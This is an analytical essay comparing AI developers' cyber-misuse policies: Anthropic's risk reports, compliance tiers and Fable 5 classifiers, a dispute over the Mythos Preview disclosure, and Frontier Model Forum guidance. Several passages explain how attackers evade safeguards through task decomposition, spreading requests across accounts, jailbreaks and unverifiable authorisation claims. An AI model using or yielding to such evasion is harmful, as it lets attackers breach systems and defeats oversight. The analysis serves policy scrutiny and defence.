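Under version 3, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports apply the policy's thresholds, so they must cover weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but covering cyber misuse is optional. However, citing its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because of greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cyber tests.

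### The two tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic does set cyber levels in another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework describes how the company meets legal requirements, such as California's transparency law for frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic summarises the two tiers:

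- Tier 1: the model gives meaningful technical help with active cyber operations that use known techniques, but it still needs human input to complete large operations.
- Tier 2: the model conducts operations completely on its own, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts in order to keep its access.

Anthropic uses the tiers to help decide which safeguards it needs before a broad release, but the summary doesn't list the safeguards for either tier. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1. It describes the blocks on offensive cyber work in Fable 5 as additional measures that it chose because the model did so well in tests. Tier 1 evidently doesn't require them.

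In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". No formal cyber threshold matches that statement, because the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't have one and the model was still in the lower tier of the compliance framework.

The claim that Mythos 5 is below Tier 2 is an argument from inability. The AI Security Institute's tests of early versions are consistent with Tier 1, but they don't show a large margin below Tier 2. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. It didn't complete attacks on a similar network with some basic defences or on a simulated industrial control system. But the older Mythos Preview had completed the industrial system attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack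 such systems.

The tiers also measure how much human help a model needs, not how much harm it enables. A model that could do only what Claude did under human direction in the 2025 espionage campaign would presumably be in Tier 1, even though the attackers got into real organisations. Someone who plans a campaign and gives a model the pieces supplies the human input that keeps the model in the lower tier.

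OpenAI can rate a model Critical, its top level, for building zero-day exploits, even if the model can't run a whole attack. Anthropic's Tier 2, as the company summarises it, requires a model to do both. The same model could therefore be at the top level in OpenAI's system and the lower level in Anthropic's.

### What Fable 5 blocks

The tiers give little guidance on which requests a model should answer. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided this by dividing cyber use into four categories, which it trained its classifiers to distinguish.

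| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, security tests of financial infrastructure, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
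| Low-risk dual use | Research from public sources, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents, studying how malware works | Allow, although the safety margin causes some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic's prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can get past security software. Anthropic prohibits this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders and often appears in real attacks. Its cyber classifiers do not cover some related crimes, including most fraud and scams, though separate classifiers cover some of these.

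Anthropic's rule on finding flaws makes sense as a definition of uplift, but it is a poor guide to which requests to refuse. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find flaws those models would catch. A user who asks the model to check some code usually doesn't know which kind of flaw it contains, and a classifier can't tell from the request either. The difference may become clear only after the model has found a flaw. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

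Anthropic enforces the categories in two stages. A classifier that reads the model's activations checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. The classifiers can therefore assess much more than a single request.

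But the categories describe activities, and a campaign may combine activities from all four. An intruder's attack may include the same network administration that is benign when a company does it on its own systems. Anthropic supplements the classifiers with other layers, including access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Offline monitoring is the most likely to connect activities in different conversations, but Anthropic's description of the categories doesn't cover how far it does so. The model's own refusals come under safety training, so they are part of one of several layers that support the classifiers.

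### What changed with Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets all users look for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 already did. Its safeguards otherwise target the same risky dual-use work as Fable 5's. Because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber skills, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, so the classifiers still block some harmless requests. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

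For source code, this change means that a classifier no longer has to estimate how hard a flaw would be for another model to find. It also fits the view, which Anthropic attributes to the security community, that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. But attackers won't disclose the flaws they find, so the safety claim depends more heavily on keeping them from turning a flaw into an exploit, with Fable 5.1 or any other model they can use.

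The system card reports mixed results on how well the underlying model refuses. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but more permissive safeguards, refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often, although the safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website reduced the problem. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

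These results cover many subjects besides cyber, but the last one matters for task decomposition. The 2025 espionage campaign relied partly on a lie of this kind, and a model that believes such lies more readily is easier to misuse the same way. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 anyway, which suggests that, for cyber, it relies mainly on classifiers and controlled access and tolerates a small decline in the model's own refusals.

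### The dispute over Mythos

Critics have also asked whether Anthropic followed its own policy when it introduced Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model affected its risk analysis in two situations:

- It publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report.
- It determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It then had 30 days to publish.

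Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that this was probably too late, because many Project Glasswing launch partners had already used the model for several weeks. If giving them access was a public deployment, Anthropic should have published the discussion then.

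The policy didn't define public deployment, but Anthropic quoted the rule on releases when explaining its decision-making in the system card for Mythos Preview, which suggests that it thought the rule applied to the April announcement. The post's author sees no principled reason to count access for the 40 or so additional organisations in April as public deployment but not the launch partners' earlier access. A commenter replies that a public deployment naturally means one that the general public can use, and that Anthropic may have written the passage when it still planned a wider release. Another commenter objects to this defence because Anthropic chose the ambiguous wording.

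The case under the 30-day rule is weaker. Anthropic began to use Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published the discussion. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model qualifies, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether Mythos Preview should have qualified, it answered that there was a strong case, but the author was less sure.

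Anthropic doesn't reply in the discussion under the post. Its best defence against the first complaint is probably the ordinary meaning of "public", but its system card makes that harder to argue. Version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model qualifies, so the same dispute could happen again.

More importantly for cyber misuse, the policy had no cyber threshold, so the critics had to argue from the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but that skill by itself didn't require the company to publish anything under the policy. The description of Cyber Operations in version 2.2 of the policy would have fitted the model well. Anthropic replaced that version on the day it began using Mythos Preview internally, although the dates alone don't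 show that the two decisions were connected.

Version 3.4 makes the gap clearer. Its rule for internal models now mentions only misalignment and automated research. If a model greatly exceeded its predecessors at cyber attacks but not in these two areas, it could remain in internal use without triggering a special analysis.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for cyber reasons even though it had no threshold that required it to. OpenAI, which did have a threshold, released Astra within days of classifying it as Critical. But a company can reverse a voluntary decision more easily than a commitment. When Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing that its safeguards weren't ready, outsiders had no published standard for checking what had changed.

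### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published on 13 February 2026, contains the industry's shared advice on these questions. It draws on discussions among the forum's member companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists Anthropic's Cyber Operations entry as a capability threshold, although Anthropic had said that it was not setting one. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic's policy no longer included the entry.

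The forum finds that most companies' cyber thresholds are versions of two basic ones. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it carries out whole attacks without human intervention.

An attacker who splits up a campaign may fit neither description, because someone who can plan the work isn't a novice and an attack they direct isn't autonomous. The forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use AI, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open how to weigh a model that helps many novices a little against one that lets a single attacker carry out a very large attack.

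#### Capability tests and safeguards

According to the forum, developers often test cyber skills before adding any safety measures, after adding safeguards, and as close to release as possible. The first test estimates the most the model can do, and the second shows how much the safeguards reduce it. OpenAI has replaced the second kind of test with separate assessments of each safeguard.

In its advice on safeguards, the forum describes tests of individual safeguards and tests of the whole system. It notes that system tests are more realistic and can reveal weaknesses that no component has by itself.

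The forum puts capability tests first, to determine whether a model needs more safeguards. Developers should base this decision on several kinds of evidence, although the forum says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. They must then verify that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level under realistic conditions. The forum doesn't prescribe a formula for weighing the results or a particular set of safeguards.

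Its most useful suggestion is to look for bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers now get stuck. Developers should test whether a model does much better than other available resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding a new exploit, writing complex malware or gaining more control inside a network, and consider how these abilities might reinforce one another. This could identify a model that helps with only the hardest step of a campaign.

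The forum also recommends aiming safeguards at the bottlenecks, for example by refusing specific questions about software flaws. Refusals are better suited to this than to blocking every harmful request, as long as the step is recognisably harmful and attackers can't get help with it elsewhere.

#### Whether it considers split-up tasks

The forum considers task decomposition mainly as a weakness of one safeguard, classifiers based on language models. It warns that attackers can get around them by breaking a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spreading requests over several accounts. As a partial solution, it describes monitoring that can detect a pattern across a user's requests even when no single request triggers a filter. It cautions that manual review is slow and that developers will find it hard to define abusive patterns without invading privacy or flagging harmless research.

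Refusal training has the same weakness, but the forum lists other limits for it. Safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so people can undo the change with further training or bypass it with jailbreaks. Someone who read only about these limits might conclude that a model that resisted both further training and jailbreaks would be safe.

The forum's description of in-house safeguard tests has a related problem. It suggests testing models with requests they should refuse, requests they should answer cautiously, and requests they should answer in full. Developers can repeat the prompts, combine them with jailbreaks and place them in longer conversations, which might reveal a task split across several requests. But each piece of a well-split campaign would count as a request the model should answer, so a model could help with all of them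 and still get a perfect score.

### How the other thresholds differ

Google DeepMind's first cyber level, as the forum quotes it, applies to a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This closely resembles the definition of uplift in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. DeepMind's level is defined by harm rather than by type of request, so it could cover jailbreaks, split campaigns and attacks that combine several models. But the definition doesn't specify the attackers or put a number on "severe", so a developer would have to estimate both to apply it.

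Google DeepMind treats refusal training as one of several control measures in the 2025 strategy that Shah and colleagues describe. Refusals alone would have been a weak basis for claiming that Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5 was safe against cyber misuse, because FAR.AI's testers could jailbreak both cheaply. xAI doesn't appear in the forum's list of thresholds.

Meta bases its thresholds on three outcomes. The first is an automated, end-to-end break-in at a company-sized network that follows best security practice. The second is automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. The third is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover most fraud and scams.

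A threshold based on an outcome seems well suited to campaigns, because it applies however many requests the attacker used. But Meta's first two outcomes have to be automated, so a campaign in which a person plans the work and a model does most of it might not count, just as it might not reach Anthropic's Tier 2. The second threshold also depends on how quickly defenders can patch their software, so the same model could cross it in one year and not in another.

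Amazon and Microsoft pay more attention to who the attacker is, and they come closest to describing the people who gain most from splitting up a task. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber attacks, could use it to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The highest of Microsoft's four levels covers a model that helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

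All these definitions depend on terms that the companies could interpret differently. The forum notes that developers have to decide for themselves what makes uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that there is little agreement on what counts as the best security practice. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

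### The developers compared

The next table compares the four developers whose thresholds differ most. "Not stated" means that the Frontier Model Forum doesn't cover the point for that company. Anthropic's capability tests may include some refusals even with safeguards off, because the company normally tests the final version of a model, which has had safety training. It doesn't say that it used a helpful-only version for the Mythos 5 cyber tests. Mythos 5 scored so high that any refusals probably made little difference, but they could matter for a model near a threshold.

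| Developer | What triggers the threshold | Is capability measured without refusals? | What the safeguards claim rests on | Are combined requests considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks to larger attacks. Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or new end-to-end attacks | Yes; any remaining refusals count as successes | Refusals, monitoring and trusted access, with no published limit on risk | Yes, in the threat model; no published test of a whole split campaign |
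| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Compliance framework: help with known techniques (Tier 1) or full autonomy (Tier 2) | Safeguards off, but the model's own refusals may remain | Mainly classifiers, a fallback model and vetted access | Yes, in tests on short tasks; not in the definitions of the tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated | Refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions, in its 2025 strategy | Not stated |
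| Meta | Automated break-ins, automated zero-day attacks, or large-scale fraud | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
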